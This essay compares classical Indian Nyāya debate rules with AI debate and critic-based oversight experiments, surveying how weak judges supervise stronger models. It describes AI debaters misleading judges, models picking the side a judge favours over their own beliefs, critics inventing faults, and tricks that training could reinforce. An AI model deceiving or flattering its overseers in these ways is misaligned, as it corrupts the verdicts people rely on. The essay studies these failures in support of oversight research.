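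The third kind of quibble is to take a figure of speech literally. When a speaker says the platforms are calling out, the quibbler objects that only the people on the platforms can call. Some people thought this was the same as the first kind, and the Caraka-saṃhitā lists only two kinds. Gautama treated them as separate because the first swaps one ordinary meaning for another, while the third replaces a figurative meaning with a literal one.

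Vātsyāyana's replies appeal to established usage and to what the speaker evidently meant. A judge who speaks the language can check both, so quibbles about blankets should rarely fool anyone. But a debater could also quibble over a technical term. To use an example that is not from the Nyāya texts, if one debater says that a difference between two groups of patients was not statistically significant, the opponent could accuse them of calling the difference unimportant. A judge who knows no statistics might accept the accusation, which suggests that the trick becomes harder to catch as the subject moves away from what the judge knows.

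### Does the soul move?

Parity objections are harder to condemn. Vātsyāyana's main example concerns whether the soul moves. The opponent answers one five-member argument with another.

| Member | Proponent | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis | The soul moves | The soul does not move |
| Reason | It is a substance with properties that cause motion | It is a substance that is present everywhere |
| Example | A lump of earth has such properties, and it moves | Ether is present everywhere, and it does not move |
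| Application | The soul is like the lump of earth | The soul is like ether |
| Conclusion | So the soul moves | So the soul does not move |

The opponent objects that an equally good comparison supports the opposite conclusion, and that the proponent has given no decisive reason to prefer the first. The opponent has found no mistake in what the proponent said about lumps of earth. In a second version of the objection, the opponent argues that the soul need not move just because a lump of earth does, since the lump is limited in size and the soul is not.

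Modern scholars usually translate the Sanskrit term jāti as something like "futile rejoinder" or "sophistical refutation". Prets (2001), in *Futile and False Rejoinders, Sophistical Arguments and Early Indian Logic*, argues that this is unfair to the early texts, though some later Buddhist authors did class such objections as faulty. The Upāyahṛdaya lists twenty of them as valid ways to refute an argument, and the Caraka-saṃhitā describes the same move, under another name, as an ordinary reply. In its example, one physician says that diseases resemble their causes, because contact with ice or cold air brings on diseases that feel cold. The other gives a good counterexample, replying that the same contact can also bring on inflammation, burning sensations and gangrene, which don't resemble cold.

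Prets thinks the objection about the soul is sound in the same way, because the earliest proofs relied on likeness to an example, and likeness alone could not show that the reason guaranteed the conclusion. He suggests that such objections pushed Indian logicians to work out what does connect the reason to the conclusion. He also notes that the opponent in the soul debate commits none of the listed grounds of defeat. Prets admits that a few parity objections look like tricks, such as the demand that the proponent prove the example as well as the thesis, though he thinks even these raise a fair doubt about whether the example is relevant. His paper examines only the two basic types closely, so it doesn't show that all twenty-four are sound.

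If Prets is right, a rule that punished every parity objection would silence some good criticism. Prets does not discuss AI, but the same risk applies to AI debate. Suppose one debater argues that a new drug is safe because a chemically similar drug is safe, and the other names a similar drug that is poisonous. The judge cannot tell which similarity matters, but has learned that chemical similarity alone does not settle the question. A ban on parity objections would have kept the judge from learning this.

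A dishonest debater can nearly always find a likeness that supports the opposite conclusion, and a weak judge may never resolve the resulting doubt. One remedy could be to allow the objection but require each side to state a general rule. In the soul debate, the rules would be that whatever has properties that cause motion moves, and that whatever is present everywhere does not. These two rules and the two claims that the soul has both features cannot all be true, so the debaters can argue about which one or more are false. A debater who relied on an irrelevant likeness would have to defend a rule that is probably easy to refute.

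### Why winning might favour the truth

Irving and colleagues assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, a debater gains more by looking for convincing truths than convincing falsehoods, even if it doesn't care about the truth or already know that it is defending it. They hoped that after enough training both debaters would try to tell the truth as persuasively as they could.

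Irving and colleagues illustrated the claim with a game. Two debaters can see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge cannot, and each debater may reveal a single pixel. Alice truthfully says that the picture shows a cat and marks a small rectangle whose centre, she says, is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, cannot admit this, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of it. Alice marks a thin rectangle around the spot and answers that a blade of grass would leave green at the rectangle's top or bottom. Bob now has to invent a reason why there is no green there. Each lie has to fit the surrounding pixels, while Alice only has to describe what she sees. Eventually they disagree about one pixel, and Alice reveals it. Irving and colleagues played this game informally with people and found it extremely difficult to lie, though they reported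 no figures.

The proposal should also help the honest side because a debater has to expose only one flaw to win, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving any of their opponent's arguments unanswered. This should make it less useful to bury an opponent in long speeches, as the Caraka-saṃhitā advised physicians to do, although the connection is an inference. Irving and colleagues warned that judges may find the rule unintuitive. A judge who is emotionally moved by one of a debater's points may go on believing it even after the opponent shows that a different point was misleading.

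They also stressed that neither debater has to lie. In a courtroom, someone must argue for the losing side, but in their game both debaters may defend the same answer, and the judge can punish a misleading statement once the opponent exposes it.

They said that whether lying is harder than refuting a lie was an empirical question, and that the answer could differ between settings. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) proposes a mathematical model of the debate game and gives examples on both sides. When debaters disagree about the solution to a set of equations, it is easy to see who is right, so the most convincing answer is also the most accurate. When they disagree about which restaurant to visit or which immigration policy is better for society, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie win. The photograph game is like the equations example because it always ends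 in a pixel that nobody can dispute.

### Experiments with a hidden text

Early experiments on debates in ordinary language gave the judge something like that pixel. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science-fiction stories from a reading test called QuALITY. The debaters could read the whole story, which averaged about 28,000 characters, but the judge could not.

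1. The judge read the question and two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and stated how likely each seemed.
2. Two debaters, whom the researchers had assigned to opposite answers, wrote opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. In each later round, the judge could ask questions and both debaters replied. A turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, and the software marked genuine quotations so that the judge could trust them.
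4. The judge ended the debate at any point by giving final probabilities, and lost a few points for every extra round.

The human debaters were mostly undergraduates from New York University's debating team. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage disappeared, with judges scoring 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and seldom engaged with what its opponent had said.

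Michael and colleagues thought it was a hopeful sign that replacing GPT-4 with more skilled human debaters raised accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, whereas GPT-4 was so bad at deception that judges were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer than for the right one. In just over half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, a dishonest consultant had kept key evidence from them, which an opponent in a debate could have supplied.

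In the human debates, judges usually turned against anyone they caught in an obvious lie, although the researchers had not told them to. But some dishonest debaters convinced the judge that their honest opponent had lied, and at least one debater with the right answer lied because they thought it was the best way to win. Michael and colleagues add that their dishonest debaters may not have found the most effective tricks.

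*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the design with AI debaters and got much better results. For the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and a model selected the one most likely to persuade the judge. Each debate lasted three rounds, and the whole transcript could not exceed 900 words.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Judge without help |
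|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not measured |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not measured |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |

Khan and colleagues' most important result for the incentive argument came from varying how persuasive the debaters were. They created 20 debaters from four language models, using different ways of selecting or revising arguments, and ranked them in a tournament by how often they won. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the better debaters. Judges were also more accurate when two copies of a more persuasive debater argued against each other. In consultancy, however, more persuasive consultants led judges into more mistakes. As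 Irving and colleagues would have predicted, skill at persuasion made judges more accurate only when an equally skilled opponent could reply.

But the judges in these experiments also had quotations they knew to be real. Khan and colleagues accept that without these quotations, a dishonest debater could have invented a different story and the judge could not have detected it. They expect debate to be useful where debaters can cite verifiable evidence. They also note that developers had trained the models to be honest, so the results may not apply to a model that is trying to deceive.

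### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested how much depended on the hidden text. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, including QuALITY, the debaters had a text that the judge could not read. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the image questions, because the weaker models could not process images.

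Debate beat consultancy overall on every type of task, including those with no hidden text. Consultancy is an easy opponent, however, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also asked the judges to answer alone. With a hidden text, every judge except the weakest did better after a debate than alone, though still worse than when it could read the text for itself. Without one, the benefit mostly disappeared:

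- GPT-3.5 did slightly better after a debate than alone.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference.
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse after a debate.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging debates between copies of itself, also did worse on the text questions. On the images it showed no clear difference.

Kenton and colleagues think the results for the two middle judges are the most relevant to oversight, because those judges were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow their arguments. For those judges, debate had little or no benefit.

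Even on QuALITY, the arguments may have contributed little to the gains. Kenton and colleagues point out that in Khan and colleagues' data, judges who saw only the quotations did better than those who also saw the arguments. More rounds of debate did not help in either study, which is surprising if the benefit comes from debaters exposing each other's mistakes. More persuasive debaters also made less difference in Kenton and colleagues' study than in the earlier one. On tasks without a hidden text, stronger debaters did not clearly gain more than weaker ones from having the right answer.

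A small review by Kenton and colleagues suggests what went wrong. They read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged incorrectly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in eleven of these the judge had made a logical mistake of its own, even though the losing debater had often found the flaw in the other side's argument. The other twelve were about general-knowledge questions chosen to tempt models into common falsehoods. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater won by reading it in a way that suited its answer. This resembles the trick with the blankets, except that the debater twisted the question rather than the opponent's words.

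Kenton and colleagues also tested a version closer to practice, in which one debater argued for the answer it would have given anyway and the other had to oppose it. When the first debater chose the wrong answer, judges noticed far more often than when a consultant argued for a wrong answer unopposed. Judges were somewhat less accurate than with a consultant when the debater chose the right answer. A developer who plans to train on the verdicts might accept this tradeoff because it makes training less likely to reinforce the model's existing mistakes.

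The experiments used models from 2022 to 2024, which are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are historical. The link to the hidden text is more likely to hold for newer models, because it comes from how the experiments worked. A genuine quotation from that text gives the judge information that the debaters' arguments can't change. The evidence for letting debaters fight to win is strongest where they can show the judge something like such a quotation.

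### Debaters who choose their own side

In most of these experiments, researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend. A model that defends a false answer is not necessarily lying, because it may believe the answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) describes an attempt to separate lying from defending a false answer. The researchers used subjective questions, recorded each model's beliefs beforehand and described the judge to it, such as one who was vindictive and sympathetic to vigilante justice. The models then chose which side to defend.

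The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge over the one they believed. They were more persuasive when they argued for their own beliefs, which somewhat supports the idea that sincerity helps. But in direct comparisons, the arguments that went against a model's beliefs were of better quality, especially in clarity and relevance.

This matters for Irving and colleagues' proposal, which lets the debaters choose their sides. If both choose the answer the judge already favours, neither has a reason to challenge it. The 2025 experiment cannot show how often this would lead a judge to a wrong answer, because its questions had no correct answers.

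### What an unnoticed trick earns

An unnoticed trick can win both a victory-seeking debate in the Nyāya tradition and an AI debate. In the Nyāya case, Vācaspati's defender could fool a ruler one day and return to honest discussion with his students the next, because he had his own reasons for using the trick and for stopping. In AI debate, training rewards the win, so the system becomes more likely to use the trick again.

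A rough calculation, again from neither literature, shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a debater uses a certain trick in 1% of its debates and wins 60% of those, compared with 50% when it argues fairly. Suppose also that each round of training makes every way of arguing more or less common in proportion to how often it wins. The odds of the trick then grow by a fifth each round, and after 26 rounds the debater uses it more than half the time. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the debater has no wish to deceive.

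The same process can also work against the trick, because the opponent is learning too and gains by exposing it. If the opponent cuts the trick's win rate to 40%, the odds that a debater uses it shrink by a fifth each round, and the trick dies out. The outcome depends on whether opponents can learn to expose a trick, and judges to recognise the exposure, before the trick becomes a habit. The 2023 and 2024 experiments cannot settle whether they can, because none trained a model on the judges' verdicts. Khan and colleagues selected and revised arguments to make them more persuasive, but winning did not change how a model argued the next time, whereas it would under reinforcement learning.

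## The case for a critic with no thesis of its own

In refutation-only debate, a debater can try to win without having an answer to defend. Nyāya authors mostly distrusted this, but a few Indian philosophers defended it, and at least one wrote a whole book of refutations. AI researchers now often use a similar setup, in which one model answers a question and a critic looks for faults in the answer.

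### Does an attack imply the opposite view?

The usual complaint is that the refuter commits to nothing. Veṅkaṭanātha, a fourteenth-century philosopher, thought this showed a lack of interest in the truth. He rejected a proposal to separate refuters who want to win from those who argue without passion. A truly dispassionate person, he said, would not be satisfied with criticism alone and would want to reach a conviction.

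Jayanta answered the complaint by arguing that attacking a thesis implies the opposite thesis. According to *The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate Discourse*, he compared the two positions to "one hand and the other hand", but added that the refuter gives no real support for the implied thesis.

Jayanta's reply fits an attack on a thesis better than an attack on the argument for it. The twelfth-century philosopher Śrīharṣa describes someone who mistakes mist on a distant hill for smoke and infers that there is a fire, and by luck there is one (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Śrīharṣa*). He used the case to show that a true belief may fall short of knowledge. It also shows that a critic can refute an argument, here by pointing out the mist, and still be wrong to deny its conclusion.

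At least one early Nyāya philosopher, Sānātani, accepted refutation without an explicit counter-thesis as a way of seeking truth. The evidence is indirect, since Keating takes it from Nicholson, who found it in Udayana's commentary. Nicholson traces the usual link between refutation and trickery to the older debating manual. If he is right, a debater without a thesis need not cheat, and a rule-maker could let critics argue without a thesis while still forbidding trickery. Veṅkaṭanātha's objection would also matter less to an overseer, who can want a conviction about the answer even if the critic does not.

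### Nāgārjuna and Śrīharṣa

The Buddhist philosopher Nāgārjuna, who lived in the first or second century, made the best-known claim to have no thesis. He taught that all things are empty, meaning that nothing has a nature of its own. In his *Vigrahavyāvartanī*, an opponent objects that this statement must then be empty too, and so cannot refute anything. Nāgārjuna replies that he has no thesis, so the fault cannot be his. He could still argue against others by drawing absurd consequences from their own beliefs. The encyclopedia entry *Śrī Harṣa* compares this method with Śrīharṣa's, which it identifies as refutation-only debate.

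Śrīharṣa's surviving philosophical work, *The Sweets of Refutation*, attacks the definitions Nyāya philosophers relied on. He tested each one by standards he thought his opponents shared. A definition had to cover every case and nothing else, avoid circularity, and pick out one property common to all the cases.

Udayana, for example, had defined knowledge as awareness of the truth that does not come from memory. Śrīharṣa answered with the case of a gambler who has to say how many shells a bookmaker is holding in his closed fist. The gambler guesses five and happens to be right. His awareness is true and doesn't come from memory, so it meets Udayana's definition, but he doesn't know how many shells there are.

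A defender could add that knowledge must come from causes that never produce a false belief. Śrīharṣa replied with another Nyāya doctrine, that a true awareness owes its truth entirely to good features of its causes. On that doctrine, the causes of the gambler's true guess were enough to guarantee its truth, so the guess still counts as knowledge. Śrīharṣa could use the doctrine without accepting it himself. *The Introduction to the Khaṇḍanakhaṇḍakhādya* (Granoff 1978) describes a similar tactic at the start of Śrīharṣa's book, where he forces an opponent to admit that the opponent's own objections presuppose the opposite view.

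One opening question is whether a debater must accept the means of knowledge before arguing. In *Śrīharṣa on Knowledge and Justification*, Timalsina (2016) reads Śrīharṣa's first argument as showing that the means of knowledge are open to inquiry. In keeping with Śrīharṣa's style, Timalsina adds that he is not proposing the thesis that Śrīharṣa was a sceptic.

Śrīharṣa thought his refutations would be useful even to people who disagreed with him. Nyāya philosophers could use some of them against rival schools, and anyone in a truth-seeking debate would have to answer them before settling on a view. This is probably the best argument for a critic with no thesis, because on this view the value of an objection doesn't depend on what the critic believes.

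Śrīharṣa was not neutral, though. On a common but disputed reading, he wanted to make room for the doctrine that only consciousness is ultimately real. He also held that every philosophical argument faces an equally persuasive counterargument. A judge would learn little from a critic who could always produce one, because the objections would be as persuasive against right answers as against wrong ones. Śrīharṣa could welcome that result, since he wanted to show the limits of reasoning, but an overseer needs to know which answers to accept.

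### One model answers and another attacks

Several AI training methods from 2026 have one model answer and another find fault. Their resemblance to refutation-only debate is an inference.

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model criticises a stronger model's answers. The stronger model then revises its answer, and the researchers keep the criticism for training only if the revision is correct and the criticism was relevant and useful. They added the relevance check because a model can reach the right answer after reading a vague comment that didn't help.

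*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) pairs a model that writes code with an auditor that can flag it. The design extends to several auditors and adds an outside check when enough of them complain. But auditors may leave the work to each other or copy each other's false alarms. The proposed remedy is to reward complaints that help reach a correct verdict and penalise false ones, although deciding which complaints helped may be hard.

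This division of labour is attractive because one flaw is enough to make an answer wrong, and the critic can find it without solving the problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives an example from a programming contest. The task was to build a tree with *n* nodes so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given total. The program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. With three nodes, for instance, the minimum is five, but the program would accept three. Without the critic, the judge reran the examples supplied with the problem and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge constructed a new test and correctly rejected the program.

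The models in this study solved 60% to 74% of the problems and correctly judged whether an answer was right 76% to 91% of the time. This comparison makes checking look easier than it is, because a checker that approved every answer would score about as well as the solver.

A critic rewarded for objecting may object to correct answers. A weak judge may believe the objection, and so may the model that gave the answer. *ReCrit* (2026) addresses the second problem by training models to respond to criticism, rewarding them for correcting a mistake or standing by a correct answer and penalising them for abandoning a correct one. This training improved accuracy after criticism on closed-form science questions in models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters.

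### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge who can already see both the problem and the proposed answer, the setting in which Kenton and colleagues had found little benefit from debate. They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The puzzles require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. They checked programs against hidden tests and puzzle answers against the correct grid.

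1. One model, the proposer, writes an answer.
2. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the answer and either agrees or disagrees with it.
3. Both argue for their positions in two rounds, speaking at the same time.
4. The judge decides whether the answer is correct.

For comparison, the researchers ran consultancy with the proposer defending its own answer. This was a fairer baseline than the older kind of consultancy, in which a consultant could have to defend an answer it had not chosen. In shorter versions, the judge saw only the answer, or the answer and the critic's opening statement.

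The researchers measured macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and wrong ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly, even if most answers are right. The table shows the gain from debate over consultancy in percentage points. It also shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, as labelled by another AI model that reviewed the transcripts.

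| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
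| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two results are not, although the experiment could have missed gains of up to three to five points. Where debate helped, it mainly made judges less likely to approve wrong answers. With Gemini, for example, the judge approved a wrong answer in 18.3% of consultancies and 8.3% of debates, and rarely rejected a right answer in either. Approving a wrong answer is the more important error to prevent in training, because it rewards the model for giving that answer.

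Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. A second consultant did not provide the same benefit on code, where it made no clear difference for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered the score for the smaller one. An overseer who only wants a verdict could therefore ask for one answer and one criticism, and skip the remaining speeches.

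Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge actually checks what the critic says. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was barely better than the judge at this. The judges also checked less when there was a critic, summarising its objection instead of testing it. In one case, the gpt-oss critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for zero, although it had none, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

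A further experiment supports the link between the gain from debate and the critic's advantage. The researchers kept the transcripts of the larger Qwen pairing but replaced the judge with the model that had played the critic. The judge's score rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy and stayed at about 0.84 in debate, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The gain also depends on the judge's instructions. With the original judge and a simpler prompt, it was 7.3 points, because the judge did better in consultancy.

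The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general law. Both conditions failed together in the unsuccessful pairings, so the results cannot show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic against the judge on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on debate. Such testing is harder for questions whose answers nobody can check, which is where oversight matters most.

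In the successful pairings, judges who saw a critic scored within three points of the critic itself, which is encouraging if the critic is honest. None of these critics had been trained on the judges' verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show how well judges would do with a critic that had learned to mislead them.

### Let the critic concede

One way to discourage false objections is to let the critic agree. Elasky and colleagues did this. Under their instructions for the programming task, the critic would lose if it opposed an answer that the judge found correct, but both sides could win if it agreed with a correct answer.

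The published figures show how much information a critic can add when it is free to agree. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong, but the share was about 85% when its critic objected and about 9% when it agreed. If the critic had to object every time, the judge could learn only from the content of an objection, not from the fact that the critic objected.

Critics still invented faults. They objected to fewer than 3% of correct puzzle answers, but the smallest critic, Qwen3.5-35B, objected to about one in six correct programs. One critic traced a correct program, skipped a step that lowered a counter, and reported that the program gave the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the faulty trace. Elasky and colleagues think invented faults are more common in code because a false trace looks plausible to a judge who doesn't run the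 program, whereas a false rule for a puzzle has to fit several worked examples.

A critic that is allowed to concede can do so too easily. The Claude critic approved about half of the wrong puzzle answers, usually because it had accepted the proposer's rule and checked the answer against that rule. If training rewarded both sides whenever they agreed and the judge approved, they would also have a shared incentive to agree on wrong answers that the judge could not fault. This is an inference, but it is close to the agreement trap that Jiang and colleagues found in their cooperative protocol. Training that lets the critic agree should therefore also penalize it for missing real faults.

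### Criticise the criticism

The other remedy is to have someone check the critic's objections. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used this remedy to train a model that checks mathematical proofs. The checker lists the faults it finds and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians had already scored the training proofs, so the researchers could reward the checker for getting close to the expert's score. The reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* is the expert's score and *s*′ is the checker's.

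Under this reward, a checker could still earn full marks if it gave a bad proof the right score but invented the faults that justified it. To fix this, Shao and colleagues added a second model that reads the checker's report and decides whether each alleged fault is real, a step they call meta-verification. They multiplied the original reward by the second model's rating, which is 0 if every alleged fault is false and 0.5 if only some are.

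The following calculation applies their rules to a fatally flawed proof, which an expert would score 0. It assumes the report is in the required format and the second model makes no mistakes.

| Checker's report | Checker's score for the proof | Reward for the score | Rating of the criticism | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only real faults | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Some real faults and some invented | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
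| Only invented faults | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No faults | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After this training, the average quality of the checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and it scored proofs as accurately as before. However, a meta-verifier both supplied the training reward and measured the improvement, so some of the gain could come from the checker learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Independent ratings by mathematicians would be stronger evidence.

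Checking the criticism helps only if it is easier than finding the fault. Shao and colleagues say it is, because the second model only has to examine the faults on the list. Irving and colleagues' proposal relies on a similar idea.

The Nyāya rule that a false accusation loses the debate has the same purpose, though this is an inference. Nyāya also made a debater lose for overlooking an opponent's fault, and the table shows why a critic needs both penalties. The second model gives full marks to a report that finds no faults, even if the proof has obvious ones, so on its own it would teach the critic to report none. The reward for matching the expert's score prevents this. Nyāya's penalty for false accusations is harsher, since a debater loses the whole debate, while a critic in the AI system can lose half the reward for a partly false report.

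The systems also differ in who exposes a false accusation. A Nyāya debater could answer it in front of the jury, but in Shao and colleagues' system the prover cannot respond, and the second model alone decides whether the checker was right.

The penalty for missed faults is harder to apply without experts, because somebody has to know that a fault exists. Shao and colleagues eventually replaced the experts with many independent checks on each new proof, and had several meta-verifications vote on every reported fault. A proof received full marks if no reported fault survived the vote. If enough of the reports giving the lowest score survived, the proof received that score. The researchers discarded the remaining cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. The researchers say its labels agreed well with expert judgements,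 but give no figure. If every check overlooked a fault, the proof would still receive full marks, and the next checker would lose reward for finding the fault.

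## The Nyāya case for fixed grounds of defeat, and Dharmakīrti's objection

Gautama lists twenty-two grounds of defeat (nigrahasthānas) in the last part of the Nyāya-sūtra (5.2). They include inventing a fault in the opponent's argument and missing a real one. Jha, in *Gautama's Nyayasutras*, translates the term as "clincher", which fits because Udayana wrote that no further discussion can take place once a debater has committed one.

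Gautama does not explain why debaters need a fixed list, but the practical reasons are fairly clear. If an assembly had to decide whether the soul is eternal before naming a winner, it would gain little from the debate. It can more easily notice that a speaker has changed his thesis or has nothing left to say. Debaters who know the list in advance also know what to avoid, and they have some protection from an assembly that dislikes their conclusion.

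In sūtra 1.2.19, Gautama defines a ground of defeat as a case of misunderstanding or of failing to understand. Vātsyāyana put six of the twenty-two grounds under failing to understand (numbers 14 to 19 in the table below) and the rest under misunderstanding. The Tarkaśāstra, a Buddhist debate manual that survives in Chinese, also lists twenty-two grounds of defeat.

### The twenty-two grounds

Many of Vātsyāyana's examples come from a dispute about whether sound is eternal. The question mattered religiously because the rival Mīmāṃsā school held that the words of the Veda are eternal. A Nyāya debater argues that sound is not eternal because the senses can perceive it, as they can a pot. His opponent replies that a universal, the common nature that all pots share, is also perceptible and yet eternal. Grounds 1, 2 and 4 are bad ways of answering this objection.

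Vātsyāyana gives no examples for grounds 8, 10 to 12, 14 to 16, 19 and 20, so the table's examples for those grounds are invented to fit his definitions.

| Kind of fault | Ground | What the debater does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing or dropping the thesis or reason | 1. Damaging the thesis | Accepts that his own example has the opposite property | "Then perhaps the pot is eternal too." |
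| | 2. Shifting the thesis | Meets an objection by asserting a different thesis | "Sound, like a pot, is not present everywhere." |
| | 3. Contradicting the thesis | Gives a reason that conflicts with the thesis | "A substance differs from its qualities, because we perceive only qualities." |
| | 4. Disowning the thesis | Denies having asserted it | "Who says that sound is not eternal?" |
| | 5. Shifting the reason | Adds a qualification after an objection | "Because things have a definite size" becomes "because they have a definite size and share one material." |
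| Irrelevant, meaningless or unintelligible speech | 6. Irrelevance | Talks about something else | He begins a proof about sound and moves on to the grammar of the word "reason". |
| | 7. Meaningless speech | Utters sounds that express nothing | He recites letters of the alphabet as his reason. |
| | 8. Unintelligibility | Says something three times that neither the assembly nor the opponent understands | He rushes through a proof full of rare words. |
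| | 9. Incoherence | Strings together unconnected words or sentences | "Ten pomegranates, six cakes." |
| Misplaced, missing, surplus or repeated parts | 10. Wrong order | Gives the members of the proof out of order | "As in a kitchen, because there is smoke, there is fire on the hill." |
| | 11. Missing part | Leaves out a member | "There is fire on the hill, because there is smoke", with no example. |
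| | 12. Surplus part | Gives more reasons or examples than the proof needs | "As in a kitchen, and as in a forge." |
| | 13. Repetition | Says the same thing again to no purpose | "Sound is eternal, sound is eternal." |
| Failing to restate, understand or answer | 14. Failure to restate | Cannot repeat an argument that the assembly has understood | He attacks the argument about smoke but cannot say what it was. |
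| | 15. Failure to understand | Does not grasp an argument that the assembly has understood | "I still don't see what you are claiming." |
| | 16. Failure to answer | Understands the argument but has no reply | He falls silent. |
| Evading, or admitting a charge by returning it | 17. Evasion | Breaks off the debate on a pretext | "I have some work to do. I will continue afterwards." |
| | 18. Admitting the charge | Returns a charge without answering it | "Your argument has the same fault." |
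| Missing a real fault or alleging a false one | 19. Overlooking a fault | Does not point out that the opponent has committed a ground of defeat | The opponent changes his thesis, and the debater argues against the new one. |
| | 20. False accusation | Declares the opponent defeated when he is not | "You have changed your thesis", when he has not. |
| Contradicting one's own doctrine | 21. Inconsistency with doctrine | Argues against a position he accepted at the start | He holds that nothing new can come into existence, then explains change by new properties coming into existence. |
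| Bogus reasons | 22. Bogus reason | Gives a reason that only appears to support the thesis | "Sound is eternal, because it is intangible." |

Vātsyāyana softened some of these rules. Debaters may repeat the thesis as the conclusion of the proof, because the repetition then has a purpose. A surplus reason counts against a speaker only if the debaters have agreed to say no more than they need. Whether speech counts as meaningless can also depend on the listener. Vācaspati's example is a man who argues in his own Dravidian language before a northerner who doesn't know it, when the same words would be a good argument to someone who did.

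The first five grounds stop a debater from escaping an objection by changing what he is defending. Vātsyāyana says that shifting the thesis is useless as well as unfair, because only a reason and an example can prove a thesis, and a second thesis is neither. To argue against shifting the reason, he describes a speaker who claims that everything in the world comes from a single source. The speaker needs an example from outside what his claim covers to support his amended reason. But anything outside "everything in the world" would have to come from some other source, which would refute him, and without an example his reason has no support.

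These rules restrict debaters more than the rule in Irving and colleagues' game, where a debater loses by switching answers but may change reasons freely. They can also be too strict. In *Indian Logic Part 03*, Shah thinks that adding to a thesis after an objection is normally a sign of a bad argument, but he makes an exception for additions that only spell out what the speaker already meant. An honest expert who simplified a claim for a weak judge and restored the missing detail when challenged would need that exception.

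### Five kinds of bogus reason

The last ground takes in a whole theory of bad reasons, which Gautama had already set out in the first book.

An inconclusive reason occurs both with the property the speaker wants to prove and without it. Intangibility is an inconclusive reason for calling sound eternal, because knowledge is intangible but not eternal. Vātsyāyana adds that tangible things aren't always non-eternal either, since he holds that atoms are both tangible and eternal.

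A contradictory reason conflicts with something the speaker has already accepted. Vātsyāyana criticizes a Yoga philosopher who says that the world ceases to be manifest because it is not eternal, but also that it still exists afterwards because nothing destroys it completely. Later logicians used the term "contradictory reason" for a different fault, a reason that proves the opposite of the thesis.

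A neutralised reason doesn't settle a question, because it presents the doubt that raised the question as evidence for one answer. For example, someone might argue that sound is not eternal because we find in it none of the properties of eternal things. But we also find in it none of the properties of perishable things, and people were in doubt because they found neither.

An unproved reason needs a proof of its own. In the argument "A shadow is a substance, because it moves," the unproved reason is that shadows move. Vātsyāyana explains that when a man walks, his body blocks one patch of light after another, and people mistake the series of dark patches for a single moving thing.

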